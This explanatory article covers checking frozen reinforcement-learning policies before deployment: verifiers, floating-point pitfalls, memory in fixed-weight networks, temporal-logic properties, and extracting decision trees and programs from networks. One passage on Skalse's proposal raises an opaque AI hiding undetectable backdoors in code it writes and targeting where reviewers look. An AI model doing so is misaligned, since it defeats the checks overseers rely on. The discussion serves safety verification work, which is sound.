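# Checking a static policy from a learning agent before it is deployed

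## What a static policy is and why it can be checked before use

In reinforcement learning and automated planning, a policy is a rule that determines which action an agent takes based on what it observes. A household thermostat, for example, follows a simple policy that turns the heat on or off depending on the temperature. A policy is static if its parameters or code no longer change once the system that produced it has finished. People or other programs can therefore examine it before it controls anything, and what they establish about it will still be true when it is used.

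A policy's design process is the learning or planning system that produces it. The word "agent" often covers both the policy and its design process, which can be confusing because the two can differ greatly in size and in how well people understand them. The design process may run for weeks and go through millions of trials, while the policy, which is what a checker examines, may be a file of numbers or a page of code.

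A vehicle approaching a fixed obstacle on a straight road might measure its speed and its gap to the obstacle, then choose between two actions, "brake" and "keep speed". If its policy is a neural network, the network passes the two measurements through layers of stored weights to compute a score for each action, and the vehicle takes the action with the higher score. If the policy is a decision tree, it is a chain of yes-or-no questions (is the gap under so many metres? is the speed over such a limit?) that ends in an action. If the policy is a program, it might be a few lines that compute the stopping distance from the speed and return "brake" unless the gap is comfortably longer.

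### How learning or planning produces a policy

Researchers usually describe the agent's world as a Markov decision process, or MDP. A state is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, which here means the gap and the speed. An action is a choice available to the agent in that state. A reward is a number the agent receives after acting, such as a small positive number for each metre of progress or a large negative number for a collision. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) writes an MDP as a tuple ⟨S, A, P, R, γ⟩. S and A are the sets of states and actions, and R gives the reward for taking an action in a state. P gives the probability of each next state, and "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the present state and action. The discount factor γ, a number from 0 up to but not including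 1, makes later rewards count for less. The return is the sum of the discounted rewards over a run, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + ⋯.

A planner that knows P and R can calculate a policy without any driving. It works backwards from the end of the task and finds the action with the best expected return in each state. Reinforcement learning estimates the same quantities by trial and error when nobody can write P down or the calculation would be too large. Q-learning, a standard method, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s. After each step, it calculates a target, which is the reward just received plus γ times the best estimate for the next state. It then moves the old estimate towards the target by a fraction called the learning rate. If the old estimate is 5, the reward is 1, the best next estimate is 10 and γ is 0.9, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. A learning rate of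 0.1 moves the estimate from 5 to 5.5.

After enough of these small corrections, the engineers stop the updates. The agent then follows a static policy, looking up the estimates for the current state and taking the action with the highest one. For large problems, a neural network replaces the table of estimates, but the policy still becomes static when the updates stop.

### Trusting the product without trusting its maker

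That procedure does not guarantee a safe policy. The rewards can leave out something that matters, and the agent may never have encountered the state in which its policy goes wrong during training. One response is to study the training until people trust it. Another is to examine the policy instead, and the argument for doing so depends on which kinds of answers people can confirm.

Joar Skalse (2023), in *Using (Uninterpretable) LLMs to Generate Interpretable AI Code*, starts from mathematics. A reader can go through a proof line by line and accept it without knowing anything about the mathematician, who may be careless or dishonest. A chess move is different. To accept a move as the right one, a person must either trust the player's skill and motives or be good at chess. (Some moves are exceptions. If a player announces mate in two, a patient beginner can try every reply.)

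Skalse compares the contrast to one in the theory of computation. Anyone can quickly check a proposed solution to a problem in the class NP, such as a completed sudoku, however much work it took to find. A checker who can also question the solver over many rounds can confirm answers to problems in a wider class, PSPACE. Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for the hardest problems in the still larger class EXP.

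Some properties of a policy are harder to check than others. Whether the vehicle's policy is the best possible one, getting the passengers there quickly and smoothly, may be as hard to confirm as whether a chess move is the best. But the policy is a fixed mathematical object, so the claim that it returns "brake" at every gap shorter than the stopping distance is either true or false, and a valid proof of it holds no matter who or what made the policy. A checker can therefore do without trust in the maker only for properties that someone has stated exactly. These cover much less than general trustworthiness, though they may include the properties that prevent a crash.

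The same post describes three ways to trust a neural network's output. People can verify each output, which defeats much of the purpose of automation. They can also examine the network, or find reasons to trust the training that produced it. Skalse's own suggestion is to have a language model write a readable program that does the job, because people can examine the program more easily than the network.

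One commenter on that post asked how the approach could be safe if it needs a powerful and opaque AI to write the program. Skalse replied that in theory nobody needs to know whether that AI is safe, provided they can verify what it produces, but that in practice they must at least be able to get it to write the code without hiding backdoors they cannot detect. A proof that covers every input works equally well against accidental and planted faults. Reading samples of the code or testing likely cases gives far less protection if the AI that wrote it knows where people will look.

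### An exchange about frozen agents

A short discussion on the forum LessWrong applied this reasoning to reinforcement learning. *Aspiration-based Q-Learning*, posted there on 27 October 2023, reports on a two-month internship under Jobst Heitzig, a mathematician at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research. The project aimed to build agents that do not maximise reward, because doing so may cause damage if the reward is a poor stand-in for what people want. Instead, the agent has to find a policy whose expected return equals a chosen number. For example, an agent with a target of ten apples should harvest ten on average over many trials.

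A commenter named Nathan suspected that this only moved the problem, since a powerful agent might go to unreasonable lengths to maximise its likelihood of harvesting the ten apples. The reply was that the algorithm looks only at the average and does not maximise that likelihood. On 28 October, Nathan tried restating the idea as one agent designing a second agent, the policy, to achieve the required return across many trials. The second agent does not learn. It might be a frozen neural network, a decision tree or code, and because it is static, humans or other programs could analyse it before anyone uses it. Nathan thought the idea sounded good on that reading, and linked to Skalse's post as a similar one.

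Heitzig did not quite accept the picture of two agents. He used "agent" to mean the whole system, in which the policy is one module alongside a world model that simulates consequences and a learning algorithm that uses the world model to improve the policy. The difference is partly one of wording, but it also matters in practice, because a checker can treat the policy as a finished product only if somebody takes it out of that system or switches off the learning module. If all the modules are deployed together, the learning algorithm can keep changing the policy, so there is no fixed second agent to analyse.

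Heitzig agreed, within limits, with checking the policy. He welcomed human inspection where both the policy and its environment are simple enough for a person to follow. For more complex cases, he suggested involving another AI, which would try to prove the policy unsafe for reasons that played no part in selecting it. He mentioned debate, in which two AIs argue opposite sides before a weaker judge, as one model for this. The requirement to use different reasons is the most useful part of his reply, because a design process has already pushed the policy to do well on whatever it measured, and checking the same measurements again will tend to give the same result.

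The proposal comes from a few paragraphs of forum comments, and neither participant tested it. The post's own results are a good reason to want a check, because its design process often missed its target. The method showed promise in multi-armed bandits, simple problems in which an action affects only the reward and never the next state, but fell short in more complex settings. For example, suppose an agent aims for a return of 10 and follows the simplest bookkeeping rule, which subtracts each reward from the return still to be earned. Half the time the first step pays 15, and no later action can remove the surplus. The other half of the time the agent ends on exactly 10, so the average is 12.5. Some later work has firmer foundations. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) gives a planning method that guarantees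 the expected totals will meet their targets.

Even a guarantee of that kind concerns averages. Heitzig expected such agents to meet their goals on average over many uses, provided that returns are bounded and chance events in the different environments are independent enough. But a policy that collects ten apples every day has the same expected return as one that collects either none or twenty with equal probability, and a vehicle with an excellent average can still hit the obstacle once in ten thousand approaches. Safety usually depends on what happens in each individual case, so a checker needs a different kind of statement and tool.

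### What a verifier can answer

A property is a precise statement that the policy must satisfy. For the vehicle, one property is that the policy returns "brake" whenever the gap is shorter than the stopping distance. A verifier is a program that takes a policy and a property as input, then proves that the property holds, reports a case where it fails, or gives up.

The failing case is a counterexample, a specific input or run on which the policy breaks the property. For example, the policy might output "keep speed" when the gap is 10 metres and the speed is 20 metres per second. Like Skalse's proofs, counterexamples are easy to check, because anyone can run the policy on those two numbers and see the fault without trusting the verifier. A result of "proved" can't be checked so quickly, so anyone who relies on it needs some reason to trust the verifier.

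A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. A program that tries a thousand random pairs of gap and speed, finds no fault and prints "proved" is unsound, since there may be a fault at a pair it did not try. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always reaches an answer. Suppose the sensors report the gap in whole metres from 0 to 100 and the speed in whole metres per second from 0 to 30. There are then 101 × 31 = 3,131 possible inputs, and a program that tries them all is both sound and complete.

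Neither quality is much use alone. A program that always prints "don't know" is sound, because it never declares anything proved, and one that tosses a coin between "proved" and "false" always reaches an answer. Achieving both can take a lot of computation. If the vehicle steers by a small greyscale camera image, 100 pixels by 100 with 256 shades, the number of possible inputs has more than 24,000 digits, so checking each one is impossible. Verifiers for neural networks instead reason about whole regions of inputs at once. Marzari and colleagues note that the time exact search needs can still grow exponentially with the size of the network, so an answer may take longer than anyone will wait.

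### What checking beforehand gains, and what it misses

If an agent keeps learning in use, each update changes its estimates or weights, so a proof about one version may not hold for the next. The agent also has to experiment to learn. The Q-learning variants in the internship project choose a random action with a set probability, because an agent that never tries new actions cannot find out whether they work better. This is harmless in a simulator, but on the road the vehicle will sometimes choose "keep speed" 10 metres from the obstacle.

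Because a static policy does not change, a checker can spend a week analysing a decision that the vehicle makes in milliseconds. A second team can repeat the check by loading the same file and entering the same gap and speed. They will get the same answer or, if the policy chooses at random between actions, the same probabilities. When a verifier finds a counterexample, the obstacle exists only as data and nobody has been in the car. The engineers can then repair or discard the policy and start again.

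The drawback of a static policy is that it does not adapt. If the brakes wear and the stopping distance grows, the policy will keep braking at the same point, whereas a learning agent might adjust. Engineers can train a new policy, but the old proof does not apply to it.

Checking a policy before use also has limits that more computing time will not remove. Marzari and colleagues argue for formal verification mainly because testing alone cannot rule out failures under rare conditions, but a proof can miss failures too. A policy's actions affect the states it meets later. For example, a vehicle that keeps its speed now may have a shorter gap a second later. The survey therefore warns that a policy can withstand disturbances at every step and still end in an accident, as small errors accumulate over a long run. To rule that out, a checker has to analyze the road as well as the policy, using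 a mathematical description of the road that may be wrong.

Verification also misses dangers that nobody wrote down. For example, a vehicle may brake perfectly for an obstacle ahead while a lorry is close behind it. If the state includes only the gap ahead and the vehicle's speed, the verifier will report "proved" despite the risk of a collision from behind.

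## Stating what is frozen and what counts as safe

Before running a verifier, the person checking the policy has to write down what will stay fixed and what the policy must do. The verifier cannot catch a mistake in either description because it assumes both are correct.

### An inventory of what affects behaviour

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, already distinguishes "learned" AI, which is static in operation, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in use. Under the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024), a designer may record data while a system is in service and use it to train a better version, but each new version must go through safety assurance again. The FAA regards how to assure systems that keep learning as a research topic.

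A "version" has to include more than the weights file, because anything in the following table can change what the vehicle does at a given gap and speed.

| Part | How it can change the vehicle's action |
|---|---|
| Parameters | A new training run produces different scores for the two actions |
| Code and libraries | An update converts the gap from metres to feet before the network receives it |
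| Numerical precision and hardware | Rounding reverses two nearly equal scores |
| Random seed | A policy that picks at random between actions takes the other one |
| Memory | Readings stored earlier in the drive affect the next decision |
| Settings and instructions | The owner switches on a comfort mode that delays braking |
| Tools | An online map that the policy consults returns a different answer |
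| Later updates | The manufacturer replaces any of these parts overnight |

For each part, the checker can fix the exact version or treat it as an input that may take any value in a stated range. EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation regulator, lists this kind of record-keeping, which it calls "configuration control", among the evidence it expects for AI systems.

Numerical precision is easy to overlook. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round off the rest. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example of 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which comes to 1 in 64-bit double precision but 0 in 32-bit single precision, because single precision rounds 2²⁴ + 1 to 2²⁴. Rounding also means that adding numbers in a different order can give a different total, and chips that do many additions in parallel may not keep to one order.

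A neural network computes its scores from long sums of this kind. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found inputs that contradicted a verifier's claims because the verifier had neglected rounding. Even a verifier that handles its own rounding carefully usually treats the network as exact mathematics. Szász and colleagues proved that such a verifier can be sound for that ideal network but unsound for the one running on the chip. Engineers can avoid this problem when the policy is small. For example, they can run every possible input on the actual chip if the vehicle's sensors report only whole metres and whole metres per second, provided the chip always adds in the same order.

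A rounding error can spread far in a large language model's answer, because the model writes one word or word fragment at a time and each choice affects the rest. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models under twelve combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size (how many questions the system handles at once). The models always took the most probable next word, so in theory the set-up should have made no difference. In one case, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one set-up, but on another "know" had 46.64% and "have" 46.65%, and the two answers diverged from there. With 16-bit numbers, the standard deviation of one model's accuracy across the twelve set-ups was about 9 percentage points on a mathematics competition and about 1 point on a different set of mathematics problems. With 32-bit numbers, the variation almost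 disappeared.

Output can be made repeatable, but producing it is slower. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for a mode that gives the same output however the system groups its requests. Even then, *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that a new chip model, driver or library can change the arithmetic, so these belong in the inventory too.

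Settings and instructions matter as much as arithmetic. In spring 2026, users complained that Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the product around the model: a lower default amount of reasoning, a bug that kept deleting the model's stored reasoning, and an added instruction to keep answers short. Customers who used the models directly through the programming interface saw no change. Anthropic's own tests did not reproduce the problems at first, so a checker who records only the model's name and reruns a standard test could miss changes like these.

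### Frozen weights that can still learn

A policy with memory can learn even when all its parameters are fixed. A recurrent neural network, for example, carries a list of numbers called the hidden state from one step to the next. The network's weights determine how each observation changes the hidden state, which then affects the next action.

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, trained such a network on 20,000 short games. In each game, the network chose 100 times between two levers that gave rewards with different, unknown probabilities, and it received its last choice and reward as inputs. They then froze the weights and tested the network on 300 new games. It still identified the better lever in each game and outperformed two standard algorithms for the problem, though not the optimal one. When they left the reward out of the inputs, performance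 fell to chance. The published curves average the best five of 100 training set-ups, so they show what such a network can achieve rather than its typical performance.

In the same month, *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) described a similar design, in which slow training sets the network's weights and the network's changing activations store the state of a second, faster learning algorithm. The idea is older than either paper, as Wang and colleagues cite work on learning with fixed weights from as early as 1990.

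*Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) describes a learning algorithm as a mapping from histories to probabilities of actions. That mapping can stay fixed while the history grows. A recurrent policy with frozen weights is therefore a static function of everything it has observed, but it can respond differently to the same current gap and speed if its history differs. If a checker enters a gap of 20 metres and a speed of 10 metres per second and sees "brake", that result shows only what the policy does at that gap and speed with one particular memory.

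A language model's context plays a similar role. This is the text the model receives before it answers, including its instructions and any record of earlier attempts. In *TextualRL*, Huai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) raised GPT-5.5's average accuracy on six benchmarks by 24.4 percentage points by revising only this text. Someone who approved the model with the old text would not have checked the system that produced the higher scores.

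Such improvement does not necessarily mean that the model is learning from its rewards. In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) gave models a record of their earlier attempts with a score beside each. The attempts helped almost as much when the researchers reversed the scores, so that the best attempts had the lowest. In a separate test on programming tasks, showing a model its worst earlier program raised the rate at which it wrote that program again from 0.7% to 3.1%. This is a problem for a checker, because bad examples can change a frozen model's behaviour even if they are labelled as bad.

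Marzari and colleagues define the verification problem for recurrent policies as determining whether any possible history could leave the policy with a memory that makes it act unsafely on the current observation. Let f be the policy, o the current observation, Y the set of unsafe outputs and H* the set of hidden states that some possible history can produce. The policy violates the property if f(h, o) is in Y for some h in H*.

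H* is hard to compute. It depends on both the environment and the policy, because the policy's actions affect what it observes. It can also be enormous. The network that played the lever games had 48 memory units, so even if each could take only ten values, there would be 10⁴⁸ combinations to consider. Verifiers therefore use an over-approximation, a set that is easier to compute and guaranteed to contain every reachable hidden state, but may also contain unreachable ones.

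Suppose the vehicle's policy stores the previous gap. An over-approximation might include a stored gap of 10 metres with a current gap of 60 metres. The gap cannot grow, because the obstacle is fixed and the vehicle never reverses, but the verifier may still report this combination as a counterexample. Marzari and colleagues note that standard methods have no test for whether a hidden state is possible, and that finding the exact set of unsafe hidden states would be intractable even with such a test.

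Engineers can reduce the problem by clearing the memory at fixed points, as Wang and colleagues did at the start of every game, so that only the history since the last reset matters. They can also leave out memory when the current observation contains everything the policy needs. In the rest of the example, the vehicle's policy has no memory and receives only the gap and the speed.

### Turning a requirement into a property

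The vehicle moves at speed v, which is at most 20 metres per second, towards a fixed obstacle at distance d. Once a second, the policy either keeps the speed or brakes at 5 metres per second squared. Braking to a halt takes v/5 seconds at an average speed of v/2, so the stopping distance is v²/10 metres. If the vehicle keeps its speed for another second, it first travels v metres. The property is that it must brake whenever

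d ≤ v + v²/10.

At 10 metres per second the limit is 10 + 10 = 20 metres, and at 20 metres per second it is 20 + 40 = 60 metres.

For a single-decision check, which ignores what happens next, the checker turns this property into two sets. The input set X contains every pair of d and v with v between 0 and 20 and d between 0 and v + v²/10. The unsafe output set Y contains every output in which the score for "keep speed" is at least as high as the score for "brake". The verifier then searches X for an input whose output is in Y. If there is none, the property holds.

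The limit on d is a curve, but VNN-LIB, a standard file format for such problems, describes input sets with linear constraints, so the checker can divide the speeds into narrow bands and use one limit for each. For speeds from 10 to 11 metres per second, a limit of 23.1 metres covers the whole band. At 10 metres per second, however, this limit requires braking 3.1 metres earlier than the original property does, so a counterexample there may be a false alarm.

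A whole-run check covers the sequence of states produced as the policy and the environment model interact. The checker specifies a set of starting states and a set of unsafe states, and the verifier tries to prove that no run from a starting state reaches an unsafe one. Here the unsafe states are those where d ≤ 0. The starting states need d > v²/10, because otherwise even immediate braking is too late. At 20 metres per second and 30 metres from the obstacle, a policy that brakes satisfies the single-decision property but still hits the obstacle at 10 metres per second.

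Temporal logic provides a notation for properties of whole runs. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, describe its best-known form, linear temporal logic, which adds the operators "next", "eventually", "always" and "until" to ordinary "and", "or", "not" and "implies". With □ for "always" and ⇒ for "implies", the vehicle's braking rule becomes

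□ (d ≤ v + v²/10 ⇒ brake).

During the run, the vehicle brakes whenever the gap is no longer than its stopping distance plus the distance it travels in one second.

The same operators can express other kinds of requirement. Manganaris and colleagues describe an office robot that must keep returning to two offices forever, must never be in the conference room while it is busy, and must visit the break room at least once. A related notation, signal temporal logic, adds numerical thresholds and time limits, and can also measure by how much a run satisfies a property. If the vehicle stops 5 metres from the obstacle, it meets the requirement d > 0 with 5 metres to spare.

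### How a property goes wrong

A property can be too weak. Engineers might first require braking only when the gap is shorter than the stopping distance. At 20 metres per second, with a stopping distance of 40 metres, the policy may then keep its speed when the obstacle is 45 metres away. A second later the gap is 25 metres, and even if the vehicle brakes then, it hits the obstacle at about 12 metres per second. A single-decision verifier will report "proved" for such a policy. A simulation or a whole-run check reveals the error, because the vehicle crashes without ever breaking the rule.

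If the engineers overreact and require braking at every distance, the property is so strong that any useful policy fails it, although a vehicle that never moves satisfies it. The counterexamples reveal the mistake because they are harmless, such as a vehicle keeping a speed of 10 metres per second when the obstacle is 500 metres away.

The correct braking rule has a milder form of this problem, since a policy that always brakes also satisfies it. If the vehicle starts 200 metres from the obstacle at 20 metres per second, that policy stops it 160 metres away. The remedy is to add a second property, for example that a vehicle that starts out moving must eventually come within 10 metres of the obstacle. If a policy brakes only when the rule requires it, the vehicle stops 5 metres away from the same start, and both properties are satisfied.

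The hardest error to notice is stating a property about the wrong variable. The policy receives a sensor reading, which may differ from the true distance to the obstacle. Suppose the sensor reads 63 metres when the true gap is 58 and the speed is 20 metres per second. The rule permits the vehicle to keep its speed because 63 is more than 60, and a second later it has 38 metres in which to stop and needs 40. If the environment model uses the same d for the reading and the true gap, the whole-run check will pass as well. The fault appears only when somebody compares the sensor's readings with measured distances. If the readings never exceed the true gap by more than 5 metres, adding 5 metres to the braking limit solves the problem.

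Specialists make this kind of mistake too. Marzari and colleagues define Y as the set of unsafe outputs, then give the example of a robot that must not drive forward into an obstacle. But their Y for this example contains the safe outputs, those in which turning left or right scores higher than going forward. A verifier given the example as printed would report a violation when the robot correctly turned away.

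Manganaris and colleagues make a smaller slip in the office robot's formula, printing the conference-room rule as □ busy ⇒ not inside, without brackets. By the usual convention, □ ("always") applies only to the symbol next to it, so the formula means that if the room is always busy, the robot is not inside it at the start. The intended rule is □(busy ⇒ not inside). In both cases the accompanying text makes the meaning clear to a reader, but a verifier would check only the formula. An easy precaution is to run every new property on one policy known to be good and one known to be bad, which would immediately expose the reversed Y.

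### Why "does no harm" resists being written down

The braking rule is easy to state because it needs only d and v, but harm depends on many more variables. Hard braking may throw a standing passenger to the floor, so the property needs a limit on deceleration. If a lorry is close behind, the property must also include the lorry's distance and speed. These requirements can conflict. Braking hard enough to avoid the obstacle may cause a collision with the lorry, and someone then has to decide which harm is worse.

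Harm also involves a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. If the vehicle stops safely but blocks an ambulance, whether it harmed the patient depends on whether the ambulance would otherwise have arrived in time. To check that, the environment model would have to include the other traffic, the patient's condition and a rule for how far ahead to look. Manganaris and colleagues say that even the more modest aim that a system should behave "as desired" is "fraught with ambiguity" until someone chooses a formal model.

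One might conclude that proving anything less is a distraction, or even a danger. Engineers who select policies for passing the braking rule may end up with one that brakes constantly and risks rear-end collisions, and people who see a certificate marked "proved" may be less likely to check for this problem.

The case for partial properties is still strong. The proof about the obstacle remains true despite the lorry, and it covers cases that no test drive would reach. If the engineers later prove a second property, about the lorry, for the same static policy, both properties hold and nobody has to redo the first proof.

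Partial properties also help with a traceability problem that the FAA describes. In conventional engineering, a designer can trace each low-level requirement back to a requirement for the whole aircraft, but nobody can do this for the thousands of weights in a neural network. A proof that the network brakes at every gap up to the limit connects the finished network to a requirement the engineers set, although it does not explain the weights.

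Shortening "proved to brake in time" to "safe" can create false confidence. Engineers can reduce this risk by stating the conditions with the result. For the vehicle, the conditions are a fixed obstacle straight ahead, an accurate sensor, an initial gap longer than the stopping distance, and brakes that deliver 5 metres per second squared.

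## Choosing between decision trees, code and neural networks

The braking rule is the same whether the policy is a tree, a program or a neural network, but it is much easier to prove for some forms than for others. A tree splits the possible gaps and speeds into a few regions and gives one action for each, while a network may combine the two measurements in thousands of sums. Manganaris and colleagues suspect that the complexity that makes learned robot policies capable also limits how confident people can be in them. If so, engineers who want a proof may have to accept a simpler policy, and they need to know how much performance they would lose.

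### Checking a tree leaf by leaf

Suppose the design process produces a tree that first tests whether the speed v is at most 10 metres per second. If it is, the tree returns "brake" when the gap d is below 15 metres and "keep speed" otherwise. At higher speeds, the gap threshold rises to 50 metres. Each of the four outcomes is a leaf of the tree. The property requires braking whenever d ≤ v + v²/10, so a "brake" leaf cannot violate it, and the checker needs to examine only the two "keep speed" leaves.

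The limit v + v²/10 rises with speed, so the worst case in any leaf combines its highest speed with its shortest gap. In the leaf for speeds up to 10, the worst case is v = 10 and d = 15. The limit there is 20 metres, so the tree keeps the vehicle at the same speed in states where it should brake. For example, if v = 10 and d = 16, the vehicle is 6 metres from the obstacle a second later and needs 10 metres to stop, so it hits the obstacle at about 6 metres per second.

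In the leaf for higher speeds, the worst case is v = 20 and d = 50, where the limit is 60 metres. A counterexample is v = 20 and d = 55. After a second the vehicle has 35 metres left but needs 40 to stop, so it hits the obstacle at about 7 metres per second.

Raising the thresholds to 20 and 60 metres repairs the tree, as long as it also brakes at exactly those gaps, because the property includes them. Two comparisons then complete the proof, and together they cover infinitely many combinations of gap and speed. At speeds up to 10, the tree keeps its speed only when the gap is more than 20 metres, and the limit is at most 20. At speeds from 10 to 20, it keeps its speed only when the gap is more than 60 metres, and the limit is at most 60.

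The repaired tree is more cautious than it needs to be. At 11 metres per second it brakes 60 metres from the obstacle, although the rule requires braking only at 23.1 metres. A vehicle moving at 1 metre per second stops 19.9 metres away, so the tree fails the second property from the previous section, that the vehicle must come within 10 metres. If another question made the tree wait until 7.5 metres to brake at speeds up to 5 metres per second, that vehicle would stop 6.9 metres away. A tree can follow the curve of the braking rule to any accuracy, but greater accuracy requires more leaves, and each "keep speed" leaf adds a comparison to the proof.

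A program could follow the curve exactly by returning "brake" whenever d ≤ v + v²/10. The proof is trivial because the code and the property are the same formula. But programs can also contain loops and stored data, and no verifier can prove or disprove every property of every program, so code is easy to check only if its author keeps it simple.

### Extracting a tree from a network

For a long time, trees were much harder to train than networks. A standard test is cart-pole, in which a policy pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. An older method for learning tree policies reached a score of only 104 out of 200 on this task after 200,000 practice runs, according to Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*. Their own method, VIPER, trains a network first and then fits a tree that imitates it:

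1. Train a neural network, and keep its return estimates Q(s, a).
2. Run the network's policy several times, recording each state and the action the network chose.
3. Draw a training set from the record, picking states in proportion to a weight that measures how much a wrong action would cost.
4. Fit a decision tree to the training set with a standard algorithm.
5. Run the tree's policy, label every state it leads to with the action the network would have chosen, add these examples to the record and go back to step 3.

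After a set number of rounds, VIPER keeps the best tree.

Step 5 comes from DAGGER, a 2011 method whose name is short for "dataset aggregation". Suppose the network, when travelling at 10 metres per second, always starts braking 25 metres from the obstacle. Its runs will then contain no example of that speed at 16 metres. A tree that copies the network imperfectly may brake a little late and reach that state, which its training data doesn't cover.

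The weight in step 3 is VIPER's own addition. For a state s it is V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a), the expected return from the network's choice minus the expected return from the worst action. If the vehicle is 200 metres away, keeping its speed might have an expected return of 100 and braking 99, so the weight is 1. At 20 metres and 10 metres per second, braking might have an expected return of 90 and keeping speed −900, so the weight is 990. A small tree cannot copy everything the network does, and the weights concentrate its few questions on the states where a wrong action could lose the most return.

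Counting the states where a policy disagrees with the network can be a badly misleading way to judge how well it performs. Bastani and colleagues constructed a corridor in which the best policy goes left almost to the end and then turns down to collect a large reward. A policy that always goes left disagrees with the best policy in only one state but collects nothing, while one that always goes right disagrees almost everywhere but collects a different reward nearly as large.

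"Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction" also proves that, with this weighting, the return lost through imitation errors grows in proportion to the length of the task, whereas the corresponding bound for DAGGER can grow with the square of the length. The theorem does not strictly cover trees, because the proof assumes that fitting the policy is a convex problem, and fitting a tree is not. It also concerns average return, so safety still needs a separate proof.

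The results from 2018 show how much easier verification became. All three trees in this table had perfect average scores in testing.

| Task | Size of tree | What the verifier checked | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | 769 nodes | How far an input can change before the action changes, at five points | Under 3 seconds per point |
| Toy Pong, with one paddle and three walls | 31 nodes | The paddle never misses the ball | Under 5 seconds |
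| Cart-pole | 3 nodes | The pole stays up for the first ten steps | 1.5 seconds |

For comparison, Bastani and colleagues ran Reluplex, a neural network verifier from 2017, on the same five points in Atari Pong. It took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of them and gave no answer on the fifth within an hour. Reluplex analysed a separately trained network rather than the one VIPER had copied, so the results are not directly comparable. Neural network verifiers have also improved since then.

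Toy Pong shows why a perfect test score isn't enough. The tree lasted the full 250 steps on average over 50 test games, but the verifier found that if the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could swing back and forth and miss it. The researchers added one question at the top of the tree so that it would choose a safer action in that case, and the verifier then proved that the repaired tree never loses. Lengthening the paddle slightly also worked.

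VIPER's trees can still be large. Its tree for playing Atari Pong perfectly was about a tenth the size of DAGGER's 7,967-node tree. However, *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) found that VIPER does not achieve the best balance of size and performance. On half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, VIPER needed 9,757 nodes to score 4,014, against 4,189 for the network. A computer can trace a decision through a tree of that size, but, as *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out, a person cannot realistically work through all of it.

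Trees also need meaningful inputs. The Pong tree received the ball's position and speed and the paddle's movements, which other software had extracted from the image. If the vehicle had only a camera, its tree would have to test the brightness of individual pixels or rely on a separate network to estimate the gap. With a separate network, the proof would cover only the estimated gap.

### The proof belongs to the tree

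A proof about a tree extracted from a network applies only to the tree, so it covers the deployed system only if engineers deploy the tree. Suppose they extract the repaired braking tree from a network that keeps the vehicle's speed constant at v = 10, d = 18. The tree brakes in that state and its proof is valid, but a vehicle running the network will crash. This could happen even if the tree and the network agreed on a million recorded states.

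Neither counterexamples nor proofs automatically carry over from the tree to the network. In the toy Pong example on the poster by Bastani and colleagues, the network has 600 neurons and the tree has 31 nodes. The network did not share the tree's fault at the edge of the screen, but the researchers could not tell whether it had others. To extend the tree's proof to the network, someone would have to prove that the network also brakes wherever the rule requires it, which means doing the network verification that the tree was meant to make unnecessary.

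### Extracting a program

*Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018) used a similar approach to obtain short programs. Engineers first write a "sketch", a grammar that limits which programs the search may consider. For the car-racing simulator TORCS, the sketch allowed programs that switch between PID controllers. These controllers, a standard engineering tool, set an action from the present error, the sum of recent errors and the latest change in the error.

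The search looks for a program whose actions are close to those of a trained network. It runs the program on the track, records what the network would do in the situations that arise, and adjusts the program to match those actions more closely. It stops when the reward no longer improves. Without the sketch, or without the extra situations, twelve hours of searching did not produce a program that could complete a lap.

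The resulting acceleration program fits in a few lines and uses only two of the 29 sensors. It was slower than the network. On the easier track it took about 62 seconds a lap, compared with 54 for the network, and on the harder one it took 2 minutes 39 seconds, compared with 1 minute 50.

The proofs covered fairly modest properties. One showed that if six engine-speed readings in a row hardly change, the acceleration command changes by less than 0.49 from one step to the next. Another gave upper and lower bounds for the commands, but Verma and colleagues acknowledge that these were of little use, since the simulator already limits the commands. Neither result shows that the car stays on the track, because proving that would require a model of the environment.

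The programs also completed four new tracks on which the networks crashed, but Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, suspected that this was only because the programs drove more slowly. They trained new networks with a reward that put less weight on speed. Of the 30 networks trained on the easier track, 13 learned to finish it, and of those, 76% also finished one new track and 69% the other. Of the 15 trained on the harder track, only 4 learned to finish it, but all 4 also finished both new tracks.

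So caution can explain much of what looked like a benefit of code, although many of the cautious networks never learned to drive. Rajabpour and colleagues still expect programs to do better on tasks that need certain kinds of organised memory, such as a stack, and argue that researchers should test those tasks instead. For the tasks in the older experiments, being able to check a program is a better reason to choose one.

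### Training the tree directly

Newer methods can train a good tree without a neural network to imitate. SYMPOL (2025) adjusts a tree's questions and actions directly through reinforcement learning. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) starts with SYMPOL trees and adds a verifier to the training loop.

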